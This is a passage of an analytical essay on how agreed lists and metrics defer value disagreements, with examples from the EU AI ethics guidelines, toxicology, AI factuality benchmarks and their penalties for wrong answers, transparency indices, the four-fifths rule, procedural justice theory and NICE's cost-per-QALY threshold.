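The final version, which appeared in April 2019, has four principles, seven requirements and an assessment list that turns each requirement into questions for developers, as Smuha (2019) describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The critical concerns remained as examples at the end, but the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were gone. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* (2019) reports that the group then invited organisations to try the assessment list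 and send comments until December 2019.

Metzinger blamed industry. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and, by Klöver and Fanta's count, another three represented industry associations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had worked to remove the term "red lines"; the lobbyist declined to comment. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined "ethics-washing" as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. When the guidelines came out, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an op-ed, extracts of which appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. But he also considered them the best in the world on the subject. In another passage that Haggstrom (2019) quotes, Metzinger found the abstract principles "at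 least acceptable" but complained that the substance had been destroyed at the level of long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission and so had a stake in its reputation, gives a different account. The group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did, not even Metzinger. She adds that on the most controversial points the members often did not divide into industry and everyone else. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her on long-term risks such as machine consciousness, where two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section stayed in. But Smuha's only examples are those long-term risks and the principle of beneficence. She doesn't say how the members divided over the red lines, so her account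 doesn't answer Metzinger's main accusation. Consensus also gives a lot of power to members who want a sentence removed, because the others need their signatures.

After people who commented on the draft asked what to do when principles conflict, the group added a section on trade-offs. This is close to what Whittlestone and colleagues recommend, but Metzinger saw the language of tensions as part of the softening, because a tension is something people weigh, and he thought some uses of AI should be ruled out without any weighing. The final text does describe certain rights as absolute, and it says developers should not proceed with a system when no trade-off is ethically acceptable. But it leaves developers to recognise that situation, and a firm building a scoring system might work through the whole assessment list without concluding that its system should be abandoned.

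### Who was in the dark?

The members of the expert group knew that they disagreed. They had argued about red lines for months, and the December draft openly acknowledged the disagreement. A footnote in the final version recorded that some members took long-term risks seriously while many others thought them unrealistic, and Metzinger published his objections straight away. The case is therefore weak evidence of concealment. The stronger complaint is that the list hides the disagreement from later readers. An engineer who downloads seven requirements and a set of questions has little reason to suspect that some members wanted a list of things nobody should build.

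Vagueness of this sort is arguably useful, and diplomats call it constructive ambiguity. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could read it as meaning some of them and Arab governments as meaning all of them. A more exact text would probably have failed. Egypt and Israel later based a peace treaty on the resolution, while Israelis and Palestinians still disagree about what it requires. Negotiators who use such a phrase know what disagreement it hides, and they expect to return to it.

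In *The emperor is naked*, Vică, Voinea and Uszkai are suspicious of such diplomacy in AI ethics. They examine the 2021 meeting of government experts that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the subject, and see rival bureaucracies fighting for moral supremacy when they should have been genuinely interested in ethics. Metzinger's definition of ethics-washing raises the same problem for the defence of vagueness, since a company hoping for delay would want talks to continue. There had already been some delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group broke off its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

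The group returned to the question eleven weeks after the guidelines, in a second report, this time on policy. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, written by three of the group's members, lists a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals first among the report's most striking proposals. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, disliked the report's enthusiasm for spreading AI but welcomed the proposed ban. It also welcomed the calls for tighter limits on biometrics and for "specific criteria for red lines", which brought back the earlier phrase. Smuha notes that the group also asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the critical concerns.

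The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and Article 5, which prohibits certain practices, has applied since February 2025. The Act adopted Metzinger and Bergmann's proposals only in part. Article 5 bans social scoring by companies as well as governments. It also forbids police to use real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for abducted children or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not ban AI systems that pose as people, but it generally requires telling users that they are dealing with a machine. It does not cover military systems. A recital on the most powerful models brings back the long-term risks in a milder form, mentioning problems of human control and models that copy themselves.

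So the group's list postponed the dispute over red lines but didn't hide it. The delay was nearly six years, though most of that was spent making a law, and a red line in voluntary guidelines would not have stopped anyone in the meantime. The case may also make lists seem less likely to hide disagreement than they are. It is well known because Metzinger complained in public and a legislature then took up the subject. If a committee softened its text and every member kept quiet, outsiders would see ordinary agreement and have no reason to study the list.

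Even the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring is partly vague. Article 5 forbids scores that lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the person's behaviour. Some scoring is now plainly illegal, but in other cases a regulator or a court will have to decide what counts as disproportionate.

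## The case that lists move disagreement into measures and thresholds

Anyone who has to say what counts as "disproportionate" must draw a line somewhere. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even scientists can't draw such a line without making a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, he reasoned, so scientists who accept one have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of some ingredient should require far more certainty than testing a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had put the question that way.

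If Rudner is right, two people can agree on the evidence and on the meaning of "safe" and still disagree about whether a drug has passed. That would explain how people who disagree about values can sign the same list and later, because of those values, argue over where to set the pass mark.

### Rat livers read three ways

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called this inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. The main example is a two-year study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a family of toxic chemicals. Regulators relied heavily on the study, so other pathologists re-examined the same liver slides. Dow's team had found tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats on the second-highest dose.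 A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27 in 1980, and seven pathologists assembled at the paper industry's request found them in 9 in 1990. The seven had a newer system for classifying growths but still disagreed, so they voted on the slides. Maine relaxed its rules after their reading.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and the public bears the risk, while one who calls them all cancers may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have removed the problem, because the higher doses left visible damage in the liver.

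The slides are weaker evidence about anyone's values. The classification system changed before the last reading, which could account for much of the fall from 27 to 9. In all three counts, rats given that dose also had significantly more tumours than untreated rats. So the pathologists agreed that dioxin caused tumours, and their disagreement about how many was enough to change the rules.

### Leaving the decision to someone else

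Richard Jeffrey (1956) answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He thought that scientists should work out how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it, rather than accept or reject it themselves. For example, a doctor about to vaccinate a child and a vet about to vaccinate a monkey may need different levels of certainty that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A scientist can serve them both by giving the probability that it is, but not by simply declaring the batch safe.

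Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.97 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it, and philosophers still disagree about which view is right. Douglas has a more practical objection. Any estimate of the risk from dioxin depends on the tumour counts, and the pathologists settled the borderline cases before anyone calculated the risk. A regulator who receives only the final probability cannot settle those cases differently.

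Jeffrey's advice would still help the invented city. The software firm could estimate the probability that each benefit claim contains a serious error and leave the cut-off to the city, so no analyst at the firm would decide how many residents get a home visit. But the city would still need a cut-off, and so would a committee writing a pass-or-fail standard for "reliable" software. The committee's members would then have to make the kind of decision Jeffrey told scientists to leave to others. Isaac Levi, another critic of Rudner, distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. That distinction doesn't help the committee either, because a pass mark is meant to guide action.

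Jeffrey's example counts against standards that set a single pass mark for every use of the vaccine. If the doctor and the vet need different levels of certainty, that mark will be wrong for at least one of them.

### What a cut-off implies about costs

Anyone who sets a cut-off on a probability is also putting a relative price on two kinds of mistake, and a little algebra shows what the price is. Suppose the software gives a claim a probability *p* of containing a serious error. If staff check the claim, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that they have troubled an innocent person, at a cost of $c_{FP}$ (FP stands for "false positive", a false alarm). If they leave it alone, there is a probability of *p* that they have missed an error, at a cost of $c_{FN}$ (a "false negative"). Checking has the lower expected cost when

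$(1 - p) \times c_{FP} < p \times c_{FN}$

which rearranges into a rule for flagging the claim:

$p > c_{FP} / (c_{FP} + c_{FN})$

If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If a miss is four times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Conversely, an official who sets the cut-off at 0.8 treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss, even if the official has never thought about it.

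The city's dispute over the adjusted software is about this ratio. The firm's adjustment removed 100 flags on recent arrivals, 20 of them correct, so a claim in that batch had, on average, a 0.2 probability of containing an error. If the finance department wants those flags back, it must think that missing an error is at least four times as bad as a needless check. The department may count a missed error in pounds while the claimants' association counts a needless check in weeks without rent money, so the two could agree on every probability and still want different cut-offs.

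The formula assumes that the software's probabilities are accurate and treats all needless checks as equally bad, although a late payment hurts a family without savings more than most. It also ignores how needless checks are distributed across groups, which is the equality office's main concern and can be measured in conflicting ways. And a city may simply set its cut-off to give its inspectors 1,200 files a year, in which case the cut-off reflects how many inspectors it has rather than what officials think of the costs.

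### Points for saying "I don't know"

"Reliable" needs the same kind of decision. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses to measure whether people can rely on what a model tells them. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a partial answer or an admission of ignorance scores 0. The firm scales the result to run from −100 to 100.

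Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and withholding an answer scores 0. A model should then answer only if it puts the chance of being right above 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, answering would gain 0.6 points and lose 0.4 on average. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead, answering at 60 per cent would gain 0.6 and lose 1.2 on average, and the threshold would rise to 75 per cent. In general, with a penalty of *k* points, the threshold is *k*/(*k* + 1). This is the cut-off rule again, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a withheld right answer as the miss.

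In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in reverse, deriving the penalty from the threshold. For answering to improve the expected score only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t*/(1 − *t*). (They give 2 as the penalty for a 75 per cent threshold, but their formula makes it 3.) They think the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but consider that impractical because the harm depends on who is asking and why. So they propose that test-makers state the threshold in the instructions, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. The instructions for AA-Omniscience tell a model that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

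The results from autumn 2026 show how much depends on that. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* standings from the start of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68 per cent, but a net score of only 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the net score with 54. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, and its sister model Gemini 4 Argon answered 48 per cent correctly and scored 46. These figures are enough to estimate how many wrong answers each model gave, and to score the same answers with other penalties:

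| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 | 47 |
| 1 (the firm's rule) | 50% | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 16 | 29 |

Each of the three models comes first under some penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point, because a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36 in their first tests. That would put Fable 5.1 narrowly ahead of Carbon. The last row is probably unfair to Fable 5.1, since a model told that it would lose 9 points for each mistake might decline to answer more often. But a hospital pharmacist and someone preparing for a quiz could both ask for a "reliable" model, look at the same answers and sensibly choose different models.

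When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it explained that it penalised wrong answers because nobody should make up facts, whereas a failed attempt at writing code can still be useful. This is an openly defended value judgment, but it would justify a much larger penalty than 1. A penalty of 1 rewards a model for guessing when it is 51 per cent sure.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to get right, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had more right answers than any model except the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The rate can make a knowledgeable model look worse than a reader might expect, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. Fable 5.1 got 68 per cent of all the questions right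 and gave wrong answers to about 22 per cent, so its rate is 22 out of the remaining 32, or about 69 per cent.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do roughly what Jeffrey asked of scientists. The model gives an answer with its confidence, and the training adds a Brier score, the squared gap between that confidence and the result. A model that is 70 per cent confident loses 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Over many questions, it loses least by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right. The pharmacist could then ignore every answer below 95 per cent confidence, and the quiz player could accept any above 50. A buyer who wanted to certify the model as reliable would still have to decide what Brier score was too high.

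### A transparency score that fell by 18 points

Since 2023, a Stanford-led team has scored the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of transparency, such as whether a company discloses the wages it pays for work on its data. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues report that ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in October 2023, and that 14 developers averaged 58 on the same indicators six months later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average of 40 and concludes that the earlier progress has deteriorated.

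The companies may well have become more secretive, but the fall of 18 points doesn't measure by how much. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators for this edition and made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points, and the newcomers could have lowered the average further.

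Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer met 58 of the old indicators and would have met 45 of the new ones without changing anything it did. If it then scores 40 on the new ones, the change in indicators accounts for 13 of the 18 lost points and the company's conduct for the other 5. The two published averages aren't enough to calculate the real split. Someone would also have to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

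Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change of criteria but still describes companies as having reduced their transparency significantly, and cites Meta's fall from 60 to 31. Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Every company was scored on the new indicators, but these two fell much further than the average, which is some evidence that they became less transparent. It isn't conclusive, because the new indicators may have been harder for some companies than for others. Several concern how people use the models, for example, and Meta and Mistral have let people download many of their models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't easily monitor their use.

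The 21-point rise in 2024 is easier to interpret because the indicators stayed the same, but some of it may have come from a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked the developers to submit reports.

There were good reasons to change the indicators, since the industry had changed and some disclosures gave readers little information. But each indicator counts for one point, so disclosing wages counts as much as disclosing any other item on the list. A trade union and a laboratory that studies dangerous uses of AI could both sign a demand for transparency, but neither would be likely to weight the indicators equally.

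### How 80 per cent became a pass mark

The DWP limit of 1.25 that the invented city considered is the inverse of the American four-fifths rule, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer could break the Civil Rights Act by using a test that treated everyone alike but screened out far more Black applicants than white ones, unless the test was related to the job. Officials then needed to know how large a difference should worry them. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals, and its 1972 guidelines set the line at 80 per cent. Four federal agencies adopted the same figure in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

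If an employer hires 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.75, which falls short of the 80 per cent threshold but would have passed at 70. In an account in Dan Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, William Burns, who was involved in the Californian work, recalled that one camp favoured 70 per cent and another 90, and said that 80 split the difference. He also described a second compromise, between people who wanted a proper statistical test and the need for something enforcement staff could use. These are one man's memories from decades later, so they deserve some caution, but the federal guidelines don't give a calculation that leads to 80.

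The result also depends on counting hires instead of rejections. If 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women pass a test, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.83, which clears the threshold. But women fail two and a half times as often as men. DWP applies the range to referrals for extra scrutiny, where nobody wants to be selected. It therefore uses a figure that a Californian panel chose for jobs to help decide which differences in British benefit software count as "notable".

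The four-fifths figure has always had limited force in American law. The guidelines let officials act on smaller differences if they are statistically and practically significant, and in 1988 four Supreme Court justices described the rule as only a rule of thumb for the courts. Congress wrote the *Griggs* principle into the statute in 1991 without any percentage. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints that rested only on such effects. An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so in 2026 rejected applicants can still sue an employer themselves and offer a low ratio as evidence, though they can expect little help from federal agencies.

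New York City's approach is closer to Jeffrey's advice. Since 2023, the city has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An applicant can read that a tool scored 0.75 for people like her and decide how to respond, though she may have few options if she needs the job.

### Does the number measure the word?

A pass mark is of little use if the number behind it measures the wrong thing. Social scientists call this problem construct validity, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021) applied the concept to AI in *Measurement and Fairness*. Nobody can observe a person's creditworthiness or need for medical care directly, so researchers infer it from what they can observe, and the inference may rest on a bad assumption. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention an American health care algorithm, in use from at least 2013, that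 gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Its designers had used the cost of care as a proxy for need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients.

Jacobs and Wallach set out several ways to test a measure. People can check whether it looks plausible, whether it covers every part of the idea it is meant to capture, including the disputed parts, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same idea. They can also check whether it is picking up something else, whether it predicts what it should, and what happens once people use it.

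The invented city could learn from the second pair of checks. Its firm trains the software on old files in which caseworkers recorded a serious error, but caseworkers find errors only in claims they examine. If they examined recent arrivals more often, the files exaggerate the difference between the groups. The city could draw a random sample of claims, have staff check them all with equal care and compare the results with the files. If the results differ, the firm's figures partly reflect which claims caseworkers chose to examine.

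Two tests can both report a "hallucination rate" and give very different results. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, then changed it to 2 per cent within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51 per cent on its own test. Neither result has to be a mistake, because the tests are different. But a hospital whose contract required a hallucination rate below 5 per cent would accept or reject the model depending on which test the contract named, and the people who agreed that the model should be "reliable" might never learn that this choice had been made.

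Construct validity also helps to separate disputes about what fairness is from disputes about whether a number captures it. Jacobs and Wallach, who borrow Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, warn against confusing the two. The finance department and the claimants' association disagree about what fairness is, so better data won't reconcile them. If the association accepted the equality office's metric and only distrusted the old files, a random sample might settle the dispute.

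### Giving reasons for a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp agree that somebody has to choose, but they think people can defend the choice in public. They would start by asking what a concept is for in a particular setting. In a court, the purpose of fairness might require consistent procedure, while in a health service it might require equal access to treatment. The metric should then match that purpose. They criticise methods that trust a panel of experts to turn values into metrics, because these methods leave open what should justify the experts' choices.

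Their example is software that decides who gets a loan. A bank could aim to approve the same share of applicants from each group, or to equalise the false positive rates, meaning the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. They cite simulations by Liu and colleagues in which a bank that equalised approvals lent to many people who couldn't afford the loans. Defaulting left these borrowers worse off than being refused would have, and in a substantial number of the simulations this harm outweighed the benefit of wider access. Equalising the false positive rates avoided the problem. A bank that preferred the second metric could therefore publish its reason, and critics could check it.

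The reason persuades only people who think fairness in lending is mainly about how loans affect borrowers' finances. Residents of a district that banks have avoided for decades might accept more defaults in exchange for getting any credit, or might want the government to subsidise the loans. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's method wouldn't make these residents agree with the bank, but they would learn from it exactly what they disagreed about. This is a good answer to the charge that metrics hide disagreement, but a weaker one to the complaint that the wrong people choose the metrics, because a software firm could follow every step without consulting a claimant.

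People also have to take the trouble to question the measures. The philosopher Ricky Mouser studies how AI researchers turn ideas like fairness into numbers. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, he is struck by how little time they spend each day deciding which metrics to use. Most look quickly for the most popular papers, he writes, and try to beat the results on the same measures. Some metrics therefore become standard for reasons that have little to do with their merits. He thinks they then serve as "sites of imagined moral consensus", because everybody can see the numbers improving without asking what they mean.

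Mouser gives no figures, so this informed observation can't show how common the habit is. But it fits what philosophers have noticed about older sciences. Douglas says that researchers usually take their level of statistical significance from their field's tradition or their software. Rudner quoted a textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, such as 5 per cent. Exceptions include Amsterdam's officials, who recorded their reasons for choosing a fairness metric, and Jackson and colleagues, who published both their penalty and its main drawback.

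The invented city could do the same for its cut-off. Before the firm sets the software to flag every claim with a probability above 0.2, officials could ask the elected council whether missing one serious error is as bad as putting four innocent people through a check. Councillors who would have nothing to say about a probability of 0.2 could debate that question without learning any statistics.

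## The case that a fair procedure can do without agreement

Suppose the council takes up that question and votes 23 to 18 for the cut-off of 0.2. The 18 still think four needless checks are too many for one caught error, but the software goes into service, and they can try to change the cut-off after the next election. Philosophers who trust procedures think politics can rarely do better than this. They expect people to go on disagreeing about values however long they talk, so they look for a fair way to decide anyway. The councillors only have to accept the result, so they need less agreement than Sunstein's judges, who have to agree on who wins.

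### A cake, a trial and a bet

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished three ways a procedure can lead to a fair result. When several people want equal slices of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last slice, which gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because people know what a fair result would be and have a procedure that reliably produces it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict only people who committed the crime, but no rules of evidence can guarantee it. Gambling is pure procedural justice. If friends make fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever each person ends up with is fair, because there is no other standard for who should have won.

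Rawls added that people must actually carry out the procedure. Nobody can justify keeping a friend's money by saying that a fair bet could have had the same result. Similarly, a software firm that picks a limit of 1.25 by itself cannot defend it by saying that a fair committee might have picked 1.25 too.

Rawls put lawmaking in the same group as trials. A legislature can follow fair rules and still pass an unjust law, and he thought his principles of justice could show when it had. On that view, the council's vote is a good way to look for the right cut-off, but the 23 may have got it wrong.

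### Waldron on counting votes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens also disagree about justice, including Rawls's principles, so they can't use those principles as an agreed test of the result. People often need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be, which Waldron called the "circumstances of politics". For example, a city has to choose one cut-off for the software even if its residents disagree about where to set it.

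A coin toss would also settle the matter and treat both sides equally, but it would ignore everyone's opinion. Waldron defends majority decision because it gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without outweighing someone else's. Similarly, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives an answer, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority to change the city's cut-off would favour the existing one.

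May's proof doesn't cover three or more options. That matters little if the council is only choosing a number. If three councillors favour limits of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.25, and each prefers limits closer to their own, 1.2 beats either of the others by two votes to one. But if they have to choose between metrics A, B and C, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the result.

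Waldron used his argument mainly against letting courts strike down laws. Judges also disagree about rights, and the US Supreme Court settles its disagreements by voting, sometimes five to four. Giving a question to judges therefore still leaves it to a majority vote, but with fewer people voting. The same is true of giving it to experts, such as the seven pathologists who voted on slides of rat liver.

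### Four conditions for a fair decision

An organisation that makes dozens of decisions a year can't hold a public vote on each of them. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, studied how American health insurers decide which new treatments to cover. They saw that reasonable people disagree about how far to favour the sickest patients over those who would benefit most, and that no principle they share is precise enough to settle it. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997) they proposed four conditions for making such decisions legitimately, which they called accountability for reasonableness. An attribute list goes only a little way towards meeting them:

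| Condition | What it requires | What a signed list provides |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it | The words, but no decisions or reasons |
| Relevance | The reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms would accept as relevant to meeting varied needs from a limited budget | Some relevant considerations, with no ranking |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | Nothing |
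| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions | Nothing |

The list helps most with relevance, because "fair" rules out some reasons, such as an official's dislike of recent arrivals. But even with "transparent" on the list, the city would still have to explain publicly why it chose 0.2, let claimants contest a flag, and give an ombudsman or a court the power to intervene.

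### Who votes, and which reasons count

These conditions contain values, since somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant and who is looking for fair terms. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Deliberative Democracy Beyond Process* (2002) that people can dispute principles about procedures just as reasonably as principles about results, and they think the two are hard to separate. If everyone should have a vote because everyone deserves equal respect, then equal respect also counts against some things a majority might vote for. Joshua Cohen gives the example of religious freedom in *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy* (1996). A majority that forbids a minority to worship can't offer reasons that the minority could be expected to accept, even if it counted every vote correctly.

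Among the invented city's claimants, settled residents far outnumber recent arrivals. If only claimants voted, and they all voted to keep inspectors away from their own group, the arrivals would be heavily outvoted and might end up with nearly all the checks. Some arrivals may also have no vote in city elections because they aren't citizens. The question of whether they should have one is similar to the original dispute about fairness.

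Waldron accepts that people disagree about procedures, but he argues that a substantive limit, such as "no group may bear more than its share of needless checks", is no less controversial. Somebody has to decide whether to adopt the limit and what "share" means, and if a court decides, the judges will vote. In a later essay, *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he distinguished the majority that wins a vote from the majority whose interests are at stake. Settled residents can vote to protect new arrivals, for example, and the risk of tyranny is greatest when the two majorities are the same people.

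That is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid politics by handing the question to judges or a technical committee. It is less useful to arrivals who have no vote, because Waldron's argument from equal respect applies to them too. Gutmann and Thompson concede part of his case by treating all their principles as provisional, so that citizens can challenge and revise them. But they would still let citizens reject the result of a fair vote as unjust.

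### A price for a year of health

England has run an unusually careful procedure of this kind for more than 25 years. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS), and the NHS must pay for those it recommends, normally within three months. In 2008 NICE endorsed Daniels and Sabin's conditions in its statement of social value judgements.

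NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients with a lung disease live three more years on existing care at a quality of 0.6, which makes 1.8 QALYs. On a new medicine they live four years at 0.7, which makes 2.8. If the medicine costs £32,000 more per patient than existing care, the NHS would pay £32,000 for one extra QALY. (NICE also discounts costs and benefits that lie further in the future.)

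The quality scores come from a questionnaire called EQ-5D and from surveys of the public. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* explains that patients report no problems, some problems or extreme problems in each of five areas, such as mobility and pain. The answers give 243 possible states of health, and an algorithm from the early 1990s assigns each state a value based on what the British public thought of it.

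Until 2026 NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Its committees usually recommended medicines that cost less than the lower figure and needed a strong case to recommend those above the upper one. A committee would probably have rejected the £32,000 medicine unless the disease was severe enough to qualify for extra weight or the company lowered its price. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's assessment, *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), NICE had no explicit threshold when it began in 1999. It adopted the range in 2004 because the figures matched its committees' earlier decisions, and as "a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access".

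The better defence came later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). NICE's chief executive, Sam Roberts, told MPs that the range began without evidence, but that economists then estimated the NHS as a whole was getting a QALY for about £15,000. NICE was therefore paying a premium for new medicines, which Roberts said people considered a fair price for innovation.

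Paying the premium takes more health from other patients than it gives if the money comes out of other care that yields a QALY for every £15,000. A medicine at £30,000 per QALY then gives its patients one year of health and takes two from other patients. At £35,000, the loss is two and a third years. Roberts dated the £15,000 estimate to about 2008 and said nobody had repeated the study, but Cross, Claxton and Hill cite estimates for 2016–17 in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (BMJ, July 2026).

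Before the change, NICE met Daniels and Sabin's conditions fairly well. Its committees included lay members and heard from patients, and it consulted on every negative decision before finalising it. It interviewed 1,000 people to find out how much more the NHS should pay to treat severe disease. Publicity was the weakest part, because the prices companies agree with the NHS are often confidential.

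### How the threshold rose

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 drug companies asked for about £2.5 billion a year more through the scheme that limits NHS spending on branded medicines. Ministers offered £1 billion over three years, and the companies refused. Meanwhile, President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported medicines and complaining that other rich countries paid too little for them. In October Roberts declined to tell the MPs whether the threshold should go up, because a higher one might mean fewer hip replacements or less money for schools, and she thought the government should make that choice.

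On 1 December the British government announced a deal with the United States that included a new range for NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000. At that point only NICE's board could change the threshold. Eight days later the health department began consulting on whether to give ministers that power. In January, while NICE was still waiting for new regulations, the science minister wrote to a committee of MPs that the deal "commits HM Government" to the increase (DSIT, 2026).

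In USTR's *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026), which the US Trade Representative's office published in April, Britain promises to pay 25 per cent more, net of discounts, for new medicines, and lists the new, higher threshold as one of two ways of doing so. In return, British medicines are exempt from new US tariffs until January 2029, provided that the big British drug companies keep to their own pricing agreements with the US government. The lower end of NICE's threshold range rose by exactly 25 per cent and the upper end by about 17 per cent.

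The other means is a change in how health gains are measured. A new version of EQ-5D has five levels for each area instead of three, which makes 3,125 possible states, and it uses new public valuations. Cross and colleagues say that the same medicine will now score more QALYs for the same benefit. If the invented lung medicine's gain rose from 1 QALY to 1.1, its cost would fall from £32,000 to about £29,000 per QALY, low enough to meet the old limit. NICE had good reason to update the values, which reflect what people thought more than thirty years ago, and was already doing so when the negotiators made the change part of the deal.

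### Public reasons or bargaining?

The government did give public reasons. In a letter to MPs, the health secretary, James Murray (2026), argued that without the deal Britain would almost certainly have faced significant tariffs, lost investment and seen companies launch fewer medicines there. By July NICE had approved nine medicines that would probably have failed under the old threshold, including one for a brain tumour that affects children. The US trade representative gave a different reason in USTR's *Successful Conclusion of the United States–United Kingdom Arrangement on Pharmaceutical Pricing* (2026), saying that partners should pay their "fair share" of the cost of research. So the two governments agreed on a number for different reasons, much like Sunstein's judges, but NHS patients who may lose other care took no part in the agreement.

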